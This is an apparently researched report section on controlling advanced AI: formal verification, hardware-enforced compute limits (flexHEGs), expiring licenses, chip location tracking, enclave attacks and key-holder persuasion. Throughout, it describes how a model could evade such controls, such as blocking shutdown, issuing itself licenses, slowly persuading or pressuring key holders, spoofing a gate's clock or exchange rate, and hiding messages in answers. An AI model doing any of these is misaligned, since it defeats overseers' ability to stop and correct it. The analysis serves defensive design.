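In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to machines in the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain failures caused by software bugs. They had no proof that the parachute would open or that a transistor wouldn't fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

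*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but replies that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. In a formal model, the assumptions are at least written down, so other people can inspect them. Engineers can also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler, more cautious controller when observations no longer match the model. A commenter on the paper objects that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring tests whether it is. Monitoring helps only if the mismatch becomes visible before the damage is done, so it works better for controlling a power grid than for preventing a leak of an AI system's weights.

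The sharpest disagreement is over DNA synthesis. Tegmark and Omohundro want synthesizers to refuse any sequence without a proof that it is safe. According to Dickson, predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said the proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

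The reply to the critics suggests proving something much narrower. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This requires modeling a tiny patch of cell surface rather than a whole body, which makes it a more plausible goal, though the reply acknowledges that it is still beyond current science. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. And passing it wouldn't prove that the DNA is safe, because a sequence could cause harm without infecting anyone, for example by making bacteria produce a poison.

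The same trade-off applies to the harm rule. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate because people disagree about borderline cases. They suggest that a specification could use a learned model of what people mean by such words, but the proof would then depend on a neural network's judgment. Measurable substitutes are easier to check, but as with all proxy rules, a capable system can satisfy them and still do harm. The reply to the critics doesn't claim to solve this problem. It describes the approach as unsuitable for chatbots and for outcomes that depend on what particular people do, and recommends it for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well.

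Access control is an even narrower target. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. A proof of this property could rule out a large class of break-ins without requiring engineers to define harm or model human behavior. The proof wouldn't help if the model persuaded an employee to reveal a password, because the password would still be valid.

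Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, argues that even a neural network with a few billion parameters is far too large for today's verification tools. Treating its arithmetic as exact would make the problem easier but would make the conclusions irrelevant to the real network. In one common 16-bit format, for example, adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 because of rounding. Requiring a proof for each action avoids this problem, because nobody has to prove anything about the network, but the proof then has to cover the action's consequences. Hatfield-Dodds argues that using a world model for this only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality.

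Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI system would need an accurate picture of the world to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This shows at most that the AI system could have such a model. The overseers need one they can inspect, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a highly accurate model of human behavior may be impossible to interpret.

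A system could also hide a message or a harmful side effect in an answer that passes every test. The reply to the critics proposes requiring a second proof that no other answer would be correct. The system can then only give that answer or refuse, so it can convey at most one bit of information. If several answers are acceptable, overseers could limit how many the system may choose from. Like Christiano's container, this does little for open-ended requests such as large programs.

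### How verified software has held up

The best-known verified kernel is seL4, which Australian researchers completed in 2009. It had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof that the code met its specification was about 200,000 lines long. The researchers found well over 100 bugs while proving this. The proof took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools, compared with about two to design and write the kernel. At the same rate, verifying 10 million lines of code would take about 23,000 person-years.

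In 2015, the US military tested seL4 in an unmanned helicopter by giving a team of professional hackers six weeks and access to part of the helicopter's computer system. The hackers couldn't reach the flight controls. This is good evidence that verification can stop skilled human attackers, but weaker evidence that it can stop an AI that is better than they are at finding flaws in whatever the proof doesn't cover.

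Hardware is one such weakness. In 2018, researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory. It affected seL4 on those processors too, although nobody had found an error in seL4's proof. The proof assumed that the processor would block such reads.

CompCert is a verified compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah published a test of C compilers that used millions of random programs and found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. In CompCert, they found wrong translations only where there was no proof or where the specification was incomplete. For example, the formal description of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. After the developers fixed these bugs, the researchers found no more wrong translations in another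 six years of processor time spent on testing.

A 2017 University of Washington study found 16 bugs in three verified systems that each ran across several computers. Some of the bugs could crash servers or give customers wrong results. None were in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most were where verified code exchanged data with unverified code, such as the software that reads files or network messages. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

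These studies suggest that verification works very well for the parts of a system it covers, and that an attacker should look for flaws just outside them. The example company would therefore benefit particularly from a gate with few connections to other software. Proving the gate's 500 lines correct would do little good if its payment requests arrived through a million lines of unverified code.

### Proofs written by AI

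The labor behind seL4 is less of an obstacle now because AI systems have become much better at writing proofs. According to the reply to the critics, the best success rate on miniF2F, a test based largely on school mathematics competitions, rose from 26% to 63% in one year. It had reached 92% by the time of Omohundro's restatement. Such tests no longer show how good AI systems are at mathematics, because by 2026 the systems were solving open research problems.

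Proofs about software were harder for AI models at first. VERINA, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a model can write a program, a specification and a proof that the two match. In the first results, OpenAI's o4-mini produced valid proofs for fewer than one task in twenty on a single attempt, though it wrote correct specifications for about half of the tasks. Models from 2026 would probably do much better, given their progress in mathematics. A checker rejects an invalid proof automatically, and the model can try again, but if the specification is wrong, the checker can accept a valid proof for a program that nobody wanted.

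Dickson expected AI systems to help with proofs but much less with world models and specifications, at least until they were already dangerously capable. Supporters want AI systems to help with all three. The danger is that a model that writes both the specification and the proof controls what it has to prove. The reply to the critics therefore proposes that human experts write the world models with help from narrow AI systems, and that they be able to inspect every part.

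That inspection could take a lot of work. Omohundro cites estimates that a formal text is 4 to 10 times as long as the ordinary text it translates, so a 20-page safety policy would become 80 to 200 pages of logic. AI systems could help people review it by searching for surprising cases that the specification allows. If a search found that the compute rule lets a model split one large training run into two, an overseer would quickly see that this defeats the purpose of the limit. A problem would be much harder to recognize in a permitted sequence of 5,000 steps that ends with a new chemical.

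## AI chips that enforce rules on their own use

A gate that requires a proof before a program runs is also a program, so the owner of an ordinary server can delete it. A developer could also break the compute rule by moving its training run to servers without a gate. But large training runs need thousands of specialized AI chips, which only a few companies can make. Several researchers have therefore proposed building the enforcement into the chips, so that an owner would have to attack the hardware or find a flaw in it to remove the enforcement.

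### What hardware adds

Like the chip in the official's USB key, an AI chip can hold a private key that it never releases. A signature made with that key shows that this particular chip took part, as long as nobody has extracted the key.

The key makes attestation possible. Suppose an auditor in another country wants to confirm that a chip in the example company's data center runs version 8 of a program that counts operations. The auditor sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the hash of its software. The random number stops the company from reusing a signature that the chip made before someone changed the software.

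Attestation exposes violations but doesn't prevent them, because a chip can run forbidden software and still sign a correct statement about it. To prevent violations, a chip must stop working when the conditions aren't met. Many phones and servers have a simple version of this, called secure boot. Their chips load firmware, the lowest level of software, only if it carries the manufacturer's signature.

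### The parts of a flexHEG

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) combines these abilities in a design called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work, which develops an idea of David Dalrymple's. The design is meant to let rival states verify claims about each other's AI chips without revealing trade secrets. The guarantees are "flexible" because authorized parties can change the rules after the chips leave the factory.

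The **guarantee processor** is a small computer next to the AI chip that applies the rules. It needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers and enough speed to check some of the AI chip's work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which has 192 similar units, so that the processor could repeat the work of any one of them. An AI chip's design is a trade secret, but the guarantee processor's design can be simple enough to publish. Parties that distrust each other could compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen processors. They could also install three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority.

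The **interlock** sits on the path that data and instructions take into and out of the AI chip. It works like Anderson's reference monitor, and the chip can remain a black box because all its results have to pass through the interlock. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for it, since operators can replace the card without redesigning the AI chip. In Nvidia's current racks, however, up to 72 chips also exchange data over faster direct links that bypass the card. An interlock on the card would therefore monitor traffic between racks but not within them, unless it also read the chips' memory.

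A rule about large training runs has to cover many chips at once, so the guarantee processors also control which chips can work together. Petrie and Aarne call this encrypted cluster formation:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips on its list, or requests them from an outside authority, which can refuse.
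3. It creates a random secret key for the data it will send, and encrypts that key separately for each approved recipient.
4. The recipients decrypt the secret key and use it to read the data.

A chip that isn't on the list can't read the data, so it can't help with the training run. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating the traffic between an H100 and the rest of the data center would take the equivalent of 0.5% of the chip's computing power, and that doing the same for the fast links between neighboring chips would take about 3%. One weakness is that all recipients of a chip's data share the same secret key, so an attacker who breaks into one of them can also forge data from the sender.

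The **secure enclosure** protects the other components from physical tampering, such as drilling or probing. A tamper-evident enclosure only shows inspectors that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one contains sensors, such as a mesh of fine wires whose electrical resistance changes if someone cuts it. When the sensors detect tampering, the enclosure erases the keys and can also destroy the AI chip, for example with a surge of electricity from a capacitor. In 1962, Wiesner wanted the same kind of protection for nuclear weapons.

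AI chips are awkward to enclose because one chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so air or coolant has to pass through the walls. They also break down often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100 chips, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, mostly by hardware problems. Technicians can't repair a chip inside an enclosure that destroys it when they open the lid, so the operator would need spare chips inside each enclosure or inspectors present at every repair.

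The guarantee processor accepts updates to its rules if enough keyholders have signed them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the number of signatures required could depend on the change. New software might need the approval of a large majority, while a smaller majority could adjust a limit within an agreed range.

### From software to new chips

The time needed to introduce these parts depends on how deeply they go into the hardware.

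| Option | Estimated time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the host computer, with attestation | Shortest, since existing products support part of it | The owner can choose to run other software |
| New firmware for existing chips | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | It relies on the chip's existing protection and usually needs the manufacturer's help |
| Added parts, such as a new network card | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | An attacker can separate them from the AI chip more easily |
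| Parts built into new AI chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | It needs the manufacturer's help and leaves out chips already sold |

These are Petrie and Aarne's rough estimates from April 2025. The last estimate includes one to four years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are too slow for the largest training runs. They wanted deployment by 2027, before companies finished building the next generation of data centers. By their estimates, this was possible only if work started immediately and went smoothly.

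They estimate that a major research program would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is little in an industry where a single data center can cost billions. Their estimates for its parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, though some are open-ended. The added cost per chip could be a bigger obstacle. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept an increase of only 1% to 2%, or about 5% if regulations required it.

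*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) mentions a prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The designers intended it as a starting point and did not try to meet all the security requirements.

### Rules that a chip can't check by itself

In Dalrymple's original vision, chips would enforce an agreed set of rules without reporting anything to anyone. Petrie and colleagues concluded that checking compliance entirely on the chip "appears unlikely to be feasible", at least in early versions. A chip could not enforce the harm rule by examining its calculations, because searching a program for security flaws takes the same calculations whether the user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Like many safety properties of AI systems, harm also has no definition precise enough for a machine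 to test.

They also thought that nobody could justify fully trusting a new device before it had been widely used. Early versions would need occasional physical inspections, and inspectors would need a register of the chips' owners and locations. This gives up much of the privacy in the original vision.

Even among purely technical rules, some are harder to enforce than others. A developer could declare every operation in a training run, and the guarantee processor could repeat a random sample to check the declarations. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the declarations would take up 10 kilobytes per second for each chip, or about 100 terabytes over twelve days for 10,000 chips. Software would then have to work out from this record whether, for example, the developer had used a forbidden training method. They consider this a promising research project that needs substantial work before anyone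 can use it.

Shavit's method would reveal the developer's secrets to the auditors. Zero-knowledge proofs would keep them hidden but take far more computation. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that a language model on the sealed hardware could read the records and report only its verdict. This would protect the secrets, but enforcement would again depend on a fallible judge, which a more capable system might mislead.

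### Counting to 10^25

The compute rule is a much better fit because it requires only a total count of operations. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, 10,000 chips together perform 10^19 a second and reach the limit of 10^25 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. By then, each chip has performed only 10^21 operations, one ten-thousandth of the limit.

A cap of 10^21 operations per chip would therefore enforce the rule correctly only for a group of exactly 10,000 chips. A run on 50,000 chips could reach 5 × 10^25 operations before any chip hit its cap, while the cap would stop a run on 100 chips at 10^23, far below the limit. To apply the rule correctly, the counter needs a record of which chips contributed to the same run.

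Petrie and Aarne propose sending the count along with the data. Each interlock keeps a list of chips and the number of operations each has performed. Whenever its chip sends data, the interlock attaches the list. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own list and, for chips that appear on both, keeps the higher number.

Suppose chip A performs 500 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 300 and sends its result back. Chip A's list now shows 500 for A and 300 for B, a total of 800. If the chips had exchanged only totals, B would have sent 800 and A would have added its own 500 again, giving 1,300. A list for 10,000 chips is about 300 kilobytes, which is tiny compared with the data the chips exchange during training. When the list's total reaches 10^25 operations, the interlock can block further data until it receives a signed approval.

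The method counts all work that could have affected a result, including work that didn't. To start the count for a new run at zero, the operator has to switch the chips off long enough to erase their memory. But the count can miss work that ended in failure. If 1,000 chips each try to solve a problem to produce training material, and only the successful one sends its answer, the count includes only that chip's operations.

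A developer could also defeat the count by splitting a run in two. The developer could save the weights, switch off the chips to reset their counters, and then load the weights again as if they were new training data. To prevent this, the interlock has to record the size and hash of all data that comes from outside the group. An auditor could then confirm that the data was, for example, text written by people.

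Another option is to accept only data whose hash an auditor saw at least three months earlier. Reaching 10^26 operations would then take ten runs with nine waits between them. The computing would take 116 days, but the waits would extend the project to about two and a half years. The interlock could still accept small amounts of newer data, as long as it added them up.

Two groups of chips could also work at the same time, each staying below the limit, and occasionally exchange weights. Petrie and Aarne think delaying outside data by a few seconds might make this impractical. The delay would do little against training methods such as Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (2023), in which groups of chips exchanged results only once every 500 steps. A cap on the amount of unexplained data would be more effective, because each exchange is still very large.

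Uncounted chips are another gap. If the company connected 5,000 ordinary chips to its 10,000 counted ones, the ordinary chips could do a third of the work. The interlocks would record how much data came from them, but not how many operations produced it. If the company used only ordinary chips, no interlock would record anything, and overseers would have to find the chips some other way.

A cruder rule limits how many chips can work together, which avoids counting operations. If the guarantee processors allow groups of at most 1,000 chips, a run of 10^25 operations takes at least 116 days. The rule still requires the same protection against outside data, but each guarantee processor only has to check the length of a list.

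### Licenses that run out

Petrie and Aarne also describe a variant of the expiring rules proposed for agreements between states. A chip would work only while it had a valid license. The license is a signed file that can also specify the oldest version of the rules the chip may use. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because someone can bring the license on a drive. The license can also arrive through a data diode, a device that lets data in but not out.

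Shorter licenses let overseers respond faster to a new danger, but they create more work, and a late renewal could stop a legitimate data center. A counter of processor cycles could replace a secure clock, but it measures use rather than elapsed time, so an owner could leave some licensed chips switched off and run them long after the overseers had stopped issuing licenses.

Licenses would let the example company shut down the model without getting a message through to it. The model could block a shutdown command, but blocking the next license would only cause it to shut down when the current one expired. The drawback is that with three-month licenses, the model might keep running for almost three months after the overseers decided to stop it. If it obtained enough signing keys, it could also issue licenses to itself.

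To limit abuse by whoever controls the licenses, chips could have a permanent fallback that lets them work slowly or in small groups without a license. But if someone found a security flaw in the fallback, overseers couldn't repair it without the chip owner's cooperation.

### Location from signal delay

Some rules concern where a chip is. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get around this by diverting chips that other countries bought legally. A satellite navigation receiver wouldn't settle the matter, because the chip's owner could feed it a false signal. The delay of a message gives a limit that is harder to fake:

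1. A landmark, meaning a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature.

Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. If the answer takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometers, because the signal has to travel there and back. The true distance is usually much shorter, since signals are slower in optical fiber, cables take detours, and signing takes time. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but not closer. The chip can't prepare its answer in advance, because the number is random.

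This precision is enough to tell which side of a border a chip is on in some places but not others. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometers away and can't be in mainland China. But Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a chip that answers a landmark there in 2 milliseconds could be in either Vietnam or China.

The measurement locates the key rather than the chip itself. If someone extracts the key from a chip in Shenzhen, a cheap computer in Singapore can use it to answer in the chip's place. The location also doesn't show who is using the chip. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centers in other countries.

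### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Chip tracking was on the market by late 2026, but in a weaker form than flexHEGs. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require newer cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software uses server data and communication delays to assess where chips are, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

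TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia's monitoring software covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as one very large data center can hold. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but hasn't disclosed any penalties for companies that don't comply. Customers install the software themselves, and it monitors chips without controlling them. A smuggler would leave it out, so the sign of smuggling would be a chip that stopped reporting.

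The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspected that prohibited users had obtained them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three tracking methods in the draft: inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chips, which is the only method that relies on hardware.

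The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate's annual defense bill included the act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cited people who said that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to include the act in the final bill, which Congress still had to pass.

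The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, said Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. His account is plausible because timing a message is easy, although protecting the key from someone who owns the chip is much harder.

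In August 2025, Nvidia publicly objected to stronger measures on security grounds, saying that its chips should have neither kill switches nor backdoors because hackers could exploit them, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) reported. This is a strong argument against a secret mechanism controlled by one company. A flexHEG would have a public design and could require several signatures, but it would still contain software able to stop thousands of chips at once. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state might try to use it for sabotage.

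Chinese officials have also warned Nvidia against tracking features and possible backdoors, according to Vietnam Star. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over similar suspicions about its H20 chip. A public design and independent inspections could address part of this concern, but China would still object to the Chip Security Act because it aims to keep chips out of China under rules that only the United States sets.

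### Attacks on secure enclaves

All these uses depend on keys staying inside the chips. Server processors with secure enclaves already offer this kind of protection, but in the fall of 2025 researchers defeated several of them with three attacks that used inexpensive equipment. The enclaves encrypt the data they keep in the server's main memory, which is on separate circuit boards. In each attack, the researchers placed a device between the processor and the memory.

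| Attack | Equipment cost | Products affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Access to protected data on Intel processors, and false attestation on AMD processors |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Theft of an attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Theft of attestation keys, which also undermined attestation for Nvidia AI chips |

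Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and teams that included Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed the other two attacks. None of the three attacks broke the underlying cipher. To protect large amounts of memory without slowing the processor, the manufacturers had used encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text, which helped the attackers.

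Intel and AMD replied that their products don't claim to withstand this kind of physical attack, and AMD said it had no plans for a fix. Nvidia said that physical security around the servers reduced the risk. These replies make sense for a cloud customer who trusts the data center's guards, but they are little help to an overseer who wants to restrain the data center's owner, because the owner employs the guards.

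A stolen attestation key can do more damage than a single opened chip because the thief can copy the key. Any computer with a copy can pose as a genuine chip running approved software in an approved place. The manufacturer can block the key, but only after someone discovers the theft.

The attacks strengthen the case for enclosures like the one in the flexHEG design, which would surround both the processor and its memory. Current AI chips have an advantage over ordinary servers because their main memory is in the same package as the processor, but their certified protection is modest. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* says that the H100 met level 2 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for security hardware. For physical protection, level 2 mainly requires that tampering leave signs. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices at level 4, the highest, and knew of no public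 attack on any of them, but they thought a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures available.

An enclosure also can't protect a device against misuse of its own commands. In 2001, two researchers at Cambridge announced that they could extract keys from an IBM security processor without opening it, even though its hardware had the highest rating. They found a series of permitted commands that made the processor release its keys in a form they could break using a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing.

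### Software access, human helpers and states

An AI system with only software access can't put a device on a memory board, so it needs a weakness it can reach through commands, like the one the Cambridge researchers used. Modern processors have had such weaknesses too. In early 2025, Google researchers disclosed that some AMD processors would accept forged updates to their internal instructions. AMD had checked the updates with an unsuitable function and a key that appeared as an example in a public standard. An attacker with administrator rights could use forged updates to defeat secure enclaves. AMD released a fix.

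Software can sometimes cause physical faults too. In 2019, researchers demonstrated an attack called Plundervolt, in which a program with administrator rights lowered an Intel processor's voltage enough to cause errors inside an enclave. Intel blocked the attack with an update. Overseers should therefore consider that a model might be able to carry out a physical attack through software, especially if it controls the data center's power or cooling.

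A model with human helpers could use the cheaper physical attacks directly. The equipment for any of the three 2025 attacks would cost at most a tenth of the example company's daily spending limit. The model would also have to persuade or pay a technician. Seals, cameras and a rule that nobody works on a server alone would help more here than better encryption.

Petrie and Aarne expect a company that cheats in secret to involve only a few trusted employees, because any of them might report it. One exception was Volkswagen, where dozens of employees helped cheat on emissions tests. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to cheat in secret, or thousands if it broke an agreement openly.

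The difficulty of an attack also depends on how many chips the attacker needs. Suppose a state's specialists can open an enclosure in a day, but half of their attempts destroy the chip. Stealing a model's weights requires only one success, or two attempts on average. Freeing 10,000 chips from the compute rule would take about 20,000 attempts and destroy another 10,000 chips. A hundred teams would need 200 days to do this, which gives other states time to notice. A firmware flaw would remove this protection, because the same commands would work on every chip.

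## The people, measurements and suppliers the mechanisms still depend on

The mechanisms rely on people who hold keys, instruments that supply measurements and manufacturers that build the parts, and they restrain only the machines that carry them. A more capable model could exploit any of these weaknesses without breaking the cryptography. For example, no enclosure or cipher would prevent three of the example company's five key holders from being persuaded to sign a new rule. Persuading them might take an afternoon, while breaking into 10,000 chips would take a state's specialists months.

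### Key holders who sign the wrong thing

On 21 February 2025, three of the six people who could approve transfers from a wallet at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit signed a transaction that they thought was routine but that gave thieves complete control of the wallet. Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025) reports that the thieves emptied it of $1.46 billion in less than three minutes. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

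The Bybit wallet required at least three approvals and received three valid ones. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) explain in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the signers saw something other than what they were approving. Check Point Research's *The Bybit Incident* points out that the thieves didn't need a flaw in the wallet's contract. Requiring several approvals protects against independent mistakes, but here the same deception fooled all the signers the thieves needed. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, employees realized that something was wrong only after the money had moved.

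The example company could give each key holder a signing device with its own small screen, and have the holders read the new limit to each other over the phone before they sign. This works for a limit like "$12,000 a day", which anyone can compare in seconds, but not for 80 pages of formal rules. If a holder asks an AI system to summarize those pages, that system becomes part of the trusted base.

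### Key holders who are talked into it

Bybit's signers would have refused if they had known what they were signing, whereas a persuaded key holder understands the rule and signs it anyway. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a typed conversation with a persuader. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

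| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, and practice | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, partly against the AI that beat them | 9.7 points |
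| AI models | An instruction to persuade with information | About 13 points |

Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

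The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly failed to notice the false ones.

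The company could therefore take the easy precaution of limiting the model to 50 words when it argues for a rule change and forbidding it to discuss the change with key holders in any other way. But the slowed AI systems were still as persuasive as the best-prepared people in the study, and a later model might be more persuasive in 50 words.

The participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and nobody tried to persuade a trained official to break a rule. Key holders who expect persuasion would probably resist it better. The effects also faded. Among participants who answered again after five to ten months, the AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading offers little protection here, because a signature stays valid after the signer changes their mind.

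Some older and much weaker evidence involves higher stakes. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* describes an informal game in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played an AI system trying to talk a gatekeeper into releasing it. He often won. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody can tell how much his success depended on the players.

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, a summary of their report for the think tank RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is never certain and that each attempt risks exposure. They recommend requiring several people to approve. How much this helps depends on how persuasive the model is. If three of five holders must approve, a 10% chance of persuading each one becomes a 0.9% chance of persuading enough of them, but a 48% chance only falls to 46%. The risk of exposure may protect the company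 better. If each of the five holders had a 30% chance of reporting an improper approach, the model would have an 83% chance of being reported.

A model could influence the key holders so gradually that no single attempt seemed worth reporting. If they use it every day to draft letters and summarize the news, it could influence them for months before anyone proposed a new rule. It could also put pressure on them without making an argument, for example by letting an important service run short of money until customers complained and the chief executive demanded a higher spending limit. Key holders who don't work for that chief executive would find it easier to refuse.

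### Correct decisions based on false data

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that pushed the plane's nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The software took that angle from a single sensor. On both flights the sensor's reading was far too high, so the software followed its rule and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

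Boeing's revised software compares two sensors and stops intervening if they disagree. That is sensible in a plane with pilots. If a gate that restrains a model followed the same rule, the model could switch it off by corrupting one sensor, so the gate should block actions when its sensors disagree.

The faulty readings on those flights were accidents, but an attacker can supply false readings on purpose. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while replaying recordings of normal operation to the plant's operators.

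Even the spending counter needs outside information. It resets to zero each day, so if the model could make the gate's clock advance a day every hour, it could spend $240,000 in 24 hours without exceeding the daily limit. If the gate converts foreign payments to dollars, it also needs an exchange rate. If the true rate is 150 yen to the dollar but the model gets the gate to use 1,500, a payment of 15 million yen, worth $100,000, would count as $10,000.

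The company can remove both inputs. It could use an ordinary quartz clock with no network connection, which might drift by ten minutes a year, but that hardly matters for a daily limit. The gate could also refuse every payment that isn't in dollars. The compute rule is harder to isolate from outside inputs because overseers need to know how many chips exist and where they are.

A valid signature shows which device reported a measurement, but someone may have tampered with what the device measures. For example, a thermometer may report 20 degrees because someone put an ice pack against it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips log every period when they are switched off, so that owners have to explain the gaps to inspectors, and that a trusted party install tamper-resistant cameras around the chips. They also warn that governments may get companies to falsify their records. An owner could report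 some chips as lost in transit and move them to a secret data center, and inspectors would have trouble telling this from a real loss. If the chips needed licenses that expire, the missing ones would at least stop working unless someone renewed their licenses.

### Trusting the toolmaker

Every program also depends on the tools that built it. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed that someone can read all of a program's source code and still miss a backdoor. The trick uses the compiler that translates the source code:

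1. The attacker changes the compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. The attacker adds a second change. Whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself, it inserts both changes.
3. The attacker translates this altered compiler once and installs the result.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source code.

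The source code of both programs is now clean, but the installed compiler adds the backdoor to every new compiler that people build from that code. Schneier's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* recounts that Thompson tried this on a real system and could log in with full rights. The victim never noticed, even after examining the compiled code, because the compiler had also corrupted the tool for examining it. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's warning that such bugs become harder to detect at lower levels, such as the instructions built into a processor.

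The company's 500-line gate has the same weakness if engineers have proved only its source code correct. A corrupted compiler could add an exception for every payment ending in 37 cents.

David Wheeler developed a test for hidden changes of this kind. His *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* calls earlier countermeasures grossly inadequate. The tester translates the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source code again. If the suspect compiler came from that source code, the final file should match the suspect compiler exactly. A hidden change would make the two files differ, unless the second compiler contained the same trick.

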